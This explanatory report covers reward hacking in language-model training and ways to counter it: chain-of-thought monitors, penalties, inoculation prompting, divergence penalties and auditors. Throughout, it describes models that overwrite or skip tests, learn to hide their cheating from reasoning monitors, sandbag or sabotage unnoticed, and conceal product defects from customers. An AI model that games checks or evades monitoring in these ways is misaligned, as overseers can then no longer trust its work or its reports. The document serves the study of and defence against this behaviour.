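All three experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Wong and colleagues expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways and that probes for them may be harder to train. Their models also answered without reasoning first, so the results don't cover penalties on written reasoning.

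The researchers also knew each loophole in advance and could label it. To test their detector without that advantage, Jiang and colleagues trained versions of it almost entirely on cheats that edited the tests, then showed them cheats that wrote the answers into the code. The version used for most of their penalties had an AUC of 0.67 on the unfamiliar kind, compared with 0.997 when it was trained on both kinds. Another version still had an AUC of 0.96, so some detectors work on a new exploit, but a designer can't tell which ones without examples of that exploit.

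## Should the penalty fall on a model's written reasoning?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* often includes a plain statement that the model intends to cheat. Before overwriting a test, a coding agent may write that a real fix looks hard and that it could make the test pass some other way. Cheating is therefore easier to detect with access to the reasoning than from the finished code alone.

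Baker, Huizinga and colleagues explain why a model's written reasoning is so revealing in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Language models learn from human text, so the reasoning that helps them most is likely to be in ordinary language. A model also continues whatever it has written, so writing down a plan to skip the tests makes skipping them more likely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that reasoning may contain signs of intended misbehaviour that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

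### What the reasoning gives away

Baker and colleagues tried such a detector while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time. The detector was GPT-4o, a weaker model prompted to look for cheating. The agent had to add features to existing code so that all the tests passed. During training it discovered two exploits that worked in nearly every environment, one that ended the run before all the tests had finished and one that skipped tests. A text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers could check what the detector had missed.

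| What the detector read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both exploits together | Flags that the text search confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Out of 1,000 such cheats, the first detector would miss about 400 and the second about 50. The last column probably understates both detectors' accuracy, because they were meant to flag any kind of cheating and the text search could confirm only two kinds. The detection rates are also based on only those two kinds. Baker and colleagues say they found few exploits that the detector had missed, but they hadn't yet searched systematically.

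### What happened when OpenAI penalised the reasoning

The obvious next step with a detector this good is to add it to the reward. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced reasoning model, using the same kind of coding tasks. The model was able to edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the tests with the model's edits but failed once the researchers reversed those edits.

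The detector was again GPT-4o, but this time it read only the reasoning. In the ordinary run, the model received its reward for passing the tests. In the penalised run, it also had to avoid triggering the detector, so cheating that was detected received no more reward than an honest attempt that failed.

Without the penalty, cheating increased steadily, but it was so open that by halfway through training the detector caught almost every case. With the penalty, the model solved more problems honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate and the detector caught almost none of it. As in the earlier break-even example, the fall in detection meant that a penalty that had favoured honest work no longer could.

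A second comparison shows roughly when the penalty stopped helping. Baker and colleagues had each model retry a problem until the detector accepted an attempt, up to 32 times. Early in training, the penalised model gave more honest solutions than the unpenalised one and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, cheats began to rise quickly among the penalised model's accepted attempts, while they stayed rare for the unpenalised model. Midway through training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce an attempt the detector accepted. That is inconvenient, but a developer can see it, unlike cheats that the detector accepts.

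The detector in the experiment read only the model's reasoning, which made exploits easier to hide. A detector that also read the model's actions would have been much more likely to notice an edited test. More complicated exploits may also require planning that a model can't easily leave out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues accept both points, but expect more capable models to need less written reasoning for the same exploit.

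### The advice to leave reasoning alone, and its cost

OpenAI's summary *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) recommends against strong optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning and advises "extreme caution" even with light pressure, which had improved the model's behaviour. A developer applying light pressure would need to stop once the model began to hide its cheating, but most environments offer no independent way to detect this. A developer who did have an independent measure of cheating could penalise the cheating it detected, and would have much less need to penalise the reasoning.

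The advice is to leave reasoning unpenalised so that it stays informative, as the Dutch fuel-card records did because no carmaker's fine depended on them. The developer has to give up a training signal that produced more honest solutions, at least for a while. Baker and colleagues call this kind of sacrifice a *monitorability tax*, where *monitorability* means how well a detector can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. The tax may also include longer and more expensive reasoning, since shorter reasoning gives a detector less to read. Unpenalised reasoning may also be unfit to show to users, but OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarise it for them.

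Keeping the detector out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure on the reasoning. While training the advanced model, OpenAI's researchers used the detector's flags to find and repair faulty environments. Exploits the model never mentioned in its reasoning were less likely to be fixed, so training could gradually have favoured them. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that it had. Penalising only the output can also change the reasoning. In small experiments with Qwen3-4B, penalising a phrase in the output also made it rare in the reasoning.

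### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), argue that developers can penalise reasoning if they also reward it for being informative. Their reward estimates the *mutual information* between a model's reasoning and its output, which is how much the reasoning helps to predict the output once the task is known. For an attempt with task x, reasoning z and output o, the estimate is

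Î = log π(o | z, x) − log [(1/K) × Σ π(o | zₖ, x)]

Here π(o | z, x) is the probability that the model gives output o after reasoning z. The sum runs over the reasoning in all K attempts at the same task, including this one. Anwar and colleagues used groups of 16 attempts.

Suppose a group has four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so Î is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, Î is zero. A model that writes ordinary, honest-looking reasoning and then cheats should score poorly, because the cheat would be about as likely after honest-looking reasoning from another attempt.

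The estimate needs no labels showing which attempts cheated. Anwar and colleagues adjust it for the length of the output, scale and cap it, then add it to the rewards for passing the task and satisfying the detector.

Informative reasoning needn't be informative about cheating, however. If Y records whether the output cheats, and X, Z and O are the task, reasoning and output, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

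The reward raises the left-hand side, but the detector depends on the first term on the right. Reasoning that reveals only which variable names the code will use adds to the second term. Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the reasoning, compared with reading the task alone, can raise the accuracy of even a perfect detector by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

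They tested the method mainly on Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, using a detector of the same size that read the task and the reasoning. They ran each setting three times.

| | Python problems | Hard mathematics problems | Translating theorems into formal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model can cheat | Write code that works only on the two visible tests | Answer with any negative number | Write an empty statement that compiles |
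| Cheating with the detector in the reward | Fell for about 400 steps, then returned | Rose, but more slowly than without the detector | Rose, but more slowly than without the detector |
| Cheating with the information reward added | Disappeared during training | Never emerged | Fell, but continued |

The Python results without the information reward resemble OpenAI's, with an early improvement followed by hidden cheating. In the other two environments, the reasoning stopped revealing the cheating even when the reward ignored the detector. Anwar and colleagues conclude that leaving reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to keep it informative. That is a fair challenge to OpenAI's advice, though these exploits are very simple. A model needs little planning to put a minus sign in front of a number, so its reasoning may have contained little evidence of the exploit. The researchers had also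 encouraged cheating, with worked examples for the Python problems and hints in the prompt for the mathematics.

Some of the gains in detector accuracy are hard to interpret. In another test, a customer-service model had learned from documents to conceal product defects and to keep the concealment out of its reasoning. When the product had a defect, the model denied it in 75.7 per cent of cases, and a detector reading its reasoning was right 72.8 per cent of the time. After 200 steps of training with the information reward, the model disclosed every defect and the detector's accuracy was 100 per cent. Because there was no deception left to find, this accuracy shows only that the detector raised no false alarms. The model's honesty is more impressive, since the reward did not directly target it.

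Anwar and colleagues also took the Python model that cheated most after training against the detector and trained it further, using only the information reward and a weak penalty for changing its outputs. The detector's accuracy recovered to about 79 per cent, its level before reinforcement learning, and cheating fell below its original level. Hidden cheating therefore seems reversible in at least some small models.

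The method requires more computation. When the researchers trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to shorten its reasoning on science questions, the median length fell from 886 tokens to 256 without reducing accuracy. A judging model's score for how much of the necessary reasoning was present fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Further training with the information reward raised that score to 0.86, but it also raised the median length to 598 tokens.

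The information reward is a proxy, and Anwar and colleagues found that models could game it unless another penalty limited how far their outputs changed. It also relies on the model's own predictions, so reasoning in a private code would count as informative as long as the model could read it. The researchers report anecdotal evidence of this and suggest using a different model's predictions instead. The method is promising enough to justify revisiting OpenAI's advice, but it would be premature to drop that advice before someone tests the method with this change on larger models and on exploits the researchers didn't plant.

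### What developers do

OpenAI still recommends keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes reinforcement learning guidelines that the company published on 29 September 2026. In them, OpenAI recommends penalising models that try to exploit their environments, but says automated graders shouldn't be able to see the models' step-by-step reasoning.

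Developers can break this rule by accident. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, graders read the models' reasoning unintentionally. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the outside AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

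Monitorability has declined anyway. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't appear to reduce it meaningfully. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without getting caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

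These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its detectors, so they are better evidence of the model's abilities than of its usual behaviour. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but a model that reveals less might also receive fewer flags.

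OpenAI's overview doesn't attribute the decline to penalties on reasoning, and there are other possible causes. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more work without writing it down. The safety experts quoted there feared that other developers would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning, which a rule about graders wouldn't prevent. They didn't necessarily think the technique had made Astra harder to monitor.

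In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. Later that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on model capability until safeguards catch up. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would then have a commercial reason to raise their monitorability scores, so the tests would need the same protection from gaming as any other penalised measure.

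## What can be used instead of a penalty, or alongside it?

The most direct alternative to a penalty is to fix the environment, as in the earlier example where the coding agent's work has to pass the original tests.

### Repairing the reward

A repair removes the reward for cheating but doesn't punish the attempt. In the earlier group of four attempts, one solved the problem honestly, one overwrote the tests and two failed honestly. After the repair, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the solution an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training therefore discourages overwriting the tests exactly as much as failing honestly. If no attempt in the group solves the problem, every reward is 0 and training has no effect on the habit. A model that has already learned to overwrite tests may therefore keep doing it on hard problems, and a customer's tests may not have the same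 protection. A small penalty for tampering is worth keeping alongside the repair, since comparing the files reliably detects tampering.

A designer can also repair a learned reward by splitting it into features, as *IR³* does, and then either leaving out the suspect ones or penalising them. Suppose a reply earns 1.0 from features that reflect quality and 0.6 from suspect ones. Leaving out the suspect features lowers the reward from 1.6 to 1.0, and a penalty with a weight of 1 subtracts another 0.6, which lowers it to 0.4. Leaving them out is gentler on a reply whose suspect feature, such as its length, happened to be useful. Both options depend on having sorted the features correctly.

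Some rewards can't be repaired, because the designer has no correct check to replace the faulty one. In the medical environment that Wong and colleagues built, the exploit is to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, which earns half a point. They could delete the half point because they had added it themselves, but a company that trains on patients' ratings can't remove the reward for agreement, because each rating mixes how accurate the answer was with how agreeable it was. In the biography environment, readers want detail, so removing the reward for the number of facts would remove part of the task. The designer could count only true facts, but would then need another detector to check each one.

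Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the same point in *Correlated Proxies* about a self-driving car. Its reward has to cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else. Many of these are hard to measure and have to be weighed against one another.

### Permitting the exploit during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions, not the reward. The training prompt includes an instruction to use the exploit, which is left out in ordinary use. A model that writes a solution that works only on the visible test is then following its instructions, so it has less reason to learn that it should cheat when nobody has asked it to.

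Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. In one test, the examples were programming solutions that passed the visible test by writing the expected answer into the code. Even when every example was a cheat, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before with two of the four inoculation prompts. It could still learn correct syntax and the habit of following instructions from the cheating examples. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using a different prompt during training than afterwards.

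The prompt's wording matters a great deal. In a test about flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying candidate prompts on the untrained model and choosing the one that elicits the most misbehaviour. Across four tests, the correlation between how much misbehaviour a prompt elicited and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method could not help choose a prompt for one model that ignored all of them.

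*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers applied the idea to the reinforcement learning that the company uses in production. They studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, such as behaving well only while someone is watching. Permitting the exploit in the training prompt reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. The aim was not to stop the exploit, which the model remains free to use throughout training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

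Results conflict on how well inoculation prevents the exploit itself. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to their puzzle prompt hinting that the test would pass. Two models cheated on nearly every puzzle during training, but hardly at all once the sentence was removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports much weaker results for coding tasks. Under four different system prompts, inoculated models cheated at average rates of 23 to 45 per cent, with wide variation. They also lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning normally adds, and under two of the prompts they did worse than the untrained model.

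Group normalisation may explain part of that loss, since the model learns nothing about solving the problem from a group in which every attempt cheats and passes. When a penalty works, honest solutions score higher than the other attempts.

*Recontextualization*, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to avoid this by using two prompts for each attempt. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then treats the answer as a response to a prompt that permits it. The coding agent would be told not to touch the tests, so most of its attempts would be honest. If it cheated anyway and earned a reward, training would associate the cheating with the permissive prompt. Training would also associate the honest solutions with that prompt, so the method depends on the skill carrying over to ordinary prompts better than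 the cheating does.

### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model can still cheat, and the right prompt brings the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes measured this on short Python problems with Qwen3.6-27B. They tested inoculation with some clean examples mixed in, as well as their own method, which replaces the English instruction with a new token that the model learns beforehand. They delete the token before release so that no user can type it.

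| Share of solutions with the test's answer written in | Prompt doesn't ask for it | User types the English instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on cheats without inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Inoculated in English | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Inoculated with the deleted token | 4.4% | 29.7% |

The last figure is close to the 31.5 per cent that the original model reached when asked. Deleting the token worked less well on another model, Gemma-4-31B, where the typed instruction still produced 73.7 per cent. The method also failed on flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour without removing it.

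Hard-coded answers are little cause for complaint when a user asks for them, but accidental triggers are more worrying. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate study with the same short title, tested models trained on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. The instruction "You write secure code" was enough to bring that misbehaviour back in inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar effect when the training data presented insecure code as educational. The models looked fine on standard tests, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the test prompt also had an educational framing. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why such triggers are hard to list. The prompts that revived a behaviour put the model in an internal state close to its state during training, and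 similar wording was a poorer predictor. That evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

*Gradient routing* is meant to delete the behaviour by sending what the model learns from flagged examples into extra parameters, which the developer removes before release. Like screening, it uses a detector without rewarding the model for evading it. In Africa and Holmes's comparison, it left less of the bad behaviour than inoculation, but it could also remove useful skill. On the Python problems, Gemma wrote correct code 32 per cent of the time after gradient routing and 63 per cent after inoculation with the deleted token.

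### Penalising any departure from known behaviour

A designer who can't list the exploits can penalise every departure from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which averages

log π(a | s) − log π₀(a | s)

over the actions a that the trained policy π takes in each situation s, where π₀ is the reference policy. If the reference model would write a certain line once in 1,000 times and the trained model writes it half the time, each such line adds log 500, or about 6.2, to the penalised measure.

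Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason why this might work, and another for measuring the distance differently. Their definition of reward hacking, given earlier, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true objective under the reference policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate motorway traffic. The true objective is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars on the ramps unable to finish their journeys.

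The correlation broke down because the trained policy had created a situation that human drivers almost never create. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how much time each policy spends in each situation taking each action, written μ(s, a), with later steps counting for less. Their distance is the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a) × (μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1)

They prove that, for any policy that stays within the situations and actions the reference policy sometimes produces,

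true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.25, so performance on the true objective may have got worse.

The two measures can differ because small changes in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail, in general, to guarantee a gain in true reward.

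Chi-squared divergence also penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy more steeply than KL divergence does. If one behaviour becomes 1,000 times as common as under the reference policy and another becomes 10 times as common, each occurrence of the first adds three times as much to the KL divergence as an occurrence of the second, but 111 times as much to the chi-squared divergence.

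Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose, they used a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, a language model trained on a weak reward model and judged by a stronger one, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The grid world's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

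| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
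| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

For the language model, distance in actions and distance in situations are the same, so only the change from KL to chi-squared matters in that column. Both penalties prevented the disasters in the second row without anyone having to describe an exploit.

The penalty also prevents some real improvement. Taking the last row as what was achievable, training with the KL penalty achieved 70 per cent of the possible improvement in traffic, about 1 per cent in the pandemic and none in glucose. The chi-squared penalty achieved 84, 11 and 86 per cent. (The tomato results show that the last row isn't a strict ceiling.) Even the best penalty of any kind that Laidlaw and colleagues tried in the pandemic achieved only 21 per cent. The best pandemic policy is probably very unlike the reference policy, and a penalty on distance penalises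 good and bad departures alike.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each one uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the weight that way. In theory, the weight should be proportional to √(1 − r²), but estimating r also takes some measurements of the true reward. Chi-squared and situation-based penalties did work over a wider range of weights.

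In language models, the ordinary KL penalty is a weak defence against cheating. Wong and colleagues used one in all their runs, and every coding run on the standard problems without an exploit penalty still ended in cheating. Raising the KL weight would have kept the models closer to where they started, but it would also have slowed learning.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tries to avoid that drawback by applying the KL penalty only to the prompt. The penalty discourages changes in how the model predicts the prompt's words, but does not constrain the reply. On three tasks where standard training produced cheating rates of up to 100 per cent, this kept the rate below 3 per cent with equal or better accuracy. If the result holds on other tasks, this method would take the least work of the options here, since it needs neither a detector nor a change to the environment.

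### Training the detector against a model that cheats

A fixed detector tends to fail because training searches for its mistakes. The developer can run that search first. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to earn high scores from a reward model without getting caught, and repeatedly retrained a detector on what it produced. The detector, which they call the *auditor*, reads the reward model's internal states. They then froze the auditor and used it to train a different model on the reward

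R′ = R × A^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that a reply is genuine and γ sets how severe the reduction is. Multiplying takes away an exploit's gain without pushing its reward below zero. It needs positive rewards to work, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

On coding tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of solutions that gamed the tests from 3.8 to 56.9 per cent. With the auditor, the share was 18.4 per cent, and the model solved slightly more problems than under ordinary training. A KL penalty reduced gaming only to 43.7 per cent, and the model solved fewer problems. Retraining the reward model on the same collection of exploits reduced gaming to 32.3 per cent, so the auditor's benefit did not come from its training examples alone. Across the three kinds of exploit that Beigi and colleagues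 tested (flattery, padding and gamed code), the auditor misclassified between 4 and 9 per cent of replies. Genuine replies with high scores kept about 80 per cent of their reward, while exploits kept 5 to 7 per cent.

The auditor was less effective against exploits unlike those in its training data. When Beigi and colleagues trained it only on flattery, gaming on code fell from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, compared with a fall to 19.6 per cent when they trained it on code. The method also can't correct faults in the preferences behind the reward model. If the people who rated the replies liked flattery, a flattering reply would count as genuine.

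Freezing the auditor brings back the original problem, because the second model can learn to exploit the auditor's remaining mistakes. Beigi and colleagues argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on the auditor than the adversary did, and true performance kept pace with the reward throughout their training. But the text-based detector in the contest experiment also looked good for a while, so a longer run would be a better test than a higher accuracy figure.

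### Teaching a model to admit the exploit

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model rely more on shortcuts, such as hints in the prompt, without a matching rise in how often it mentions them. Turpin and colleagues' *Teaching models to verbalize reward hacking in chain-of-thought reasoning* (2025) introduced *verbalization fine-tuning*, which trains models to acknowledge an exploit in their written reasoning. A coding agent trained this way would write that it is changing the test because it can't find the bug.

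Training a model to admit exploits in its reasoning doesn't make cheating any less rewarding, but it helps a detector that reads the reasoning catch more of it. Subtracting reward for admissions would give the model a reason to stop making them, which is what happened when OpenAI penalised reasoning. The developer can safely count the admissions and use them to find environments that need repair. A model might also learn to admit only the kinds of exploit in its training examples, so a lack of admissions would be weak evidence that it isn't using a new kind.

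### Keeping a second detector out of training

The designer still has to check separately whether any of these methods has worked. After training with a penalty, the penalised measure will be low if the model has stopped cheating, but also if it has learned to evade the detector. A second detector that has no effect on the reward can distinguish the two cases.

If the second detector flags a share q of attempts, the share that really cheat is

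x = (q − f) / (p − f)

where p and f are its detection and false-positive rates. Suppose both detectors flag half of all attempts before the penalty. Afterwards the penalised detector flags 5 per cent and the other flags 40 per cent. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.05 for the second detector, cheating has fallen only from 53 to 41 per cent. The answer is sensitive to p. If the second detector's own detection rate has dropped to 0.6, cheating has actually risen to 64 per cent.

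That drop can happen even when nobody trained against the second detector, as it did with the three unused judging models in the LeetCode experiment. A held-out detector should therefore have different inputs and training data from the penalised one. The designer also needs to label some attempts by hand, including ones that neither detector flagged. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged attempts contain no cheats, the true share of cheats among unflagged attempts is very probably below 1 per cent.

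A held-out detector can also guide development without being part of the reward. Suppose one in five training methods produces an honest model, and the detector passes 90 per cent of honest models and 10 per cent of cheating ones. If attempts are independent, a developer who discards every model that fails and tries another method will end up with an honest one 69 per cent of the time, after about four attempts on average. If the developer instead penalises models that fail during training, and models can easily learn to pass, every model will pass and only 20 per cent will be honest. A developer who keeps adjusting one method until its model passes has also begun to optimise against the detector.

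Keeping a detector out of training means losing any improvement the model could have gained from training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more willing to train on some measures of good behaviour while reserving others for evaluation, and that training against sufficiently strong and varied measures may be safe. The argument is tentative, and the essay acknowledges that such training also partly selects for hidden misbehaviour.

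Keeping the two sets apart is hard. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to accidentally put training pressure on something meant to be held out. For example, if a developer trains a model on scenarios that resemble its safety tests, the model could learn to recognise the tests, and its good results would no longer indicate how it behaves elsewhere.
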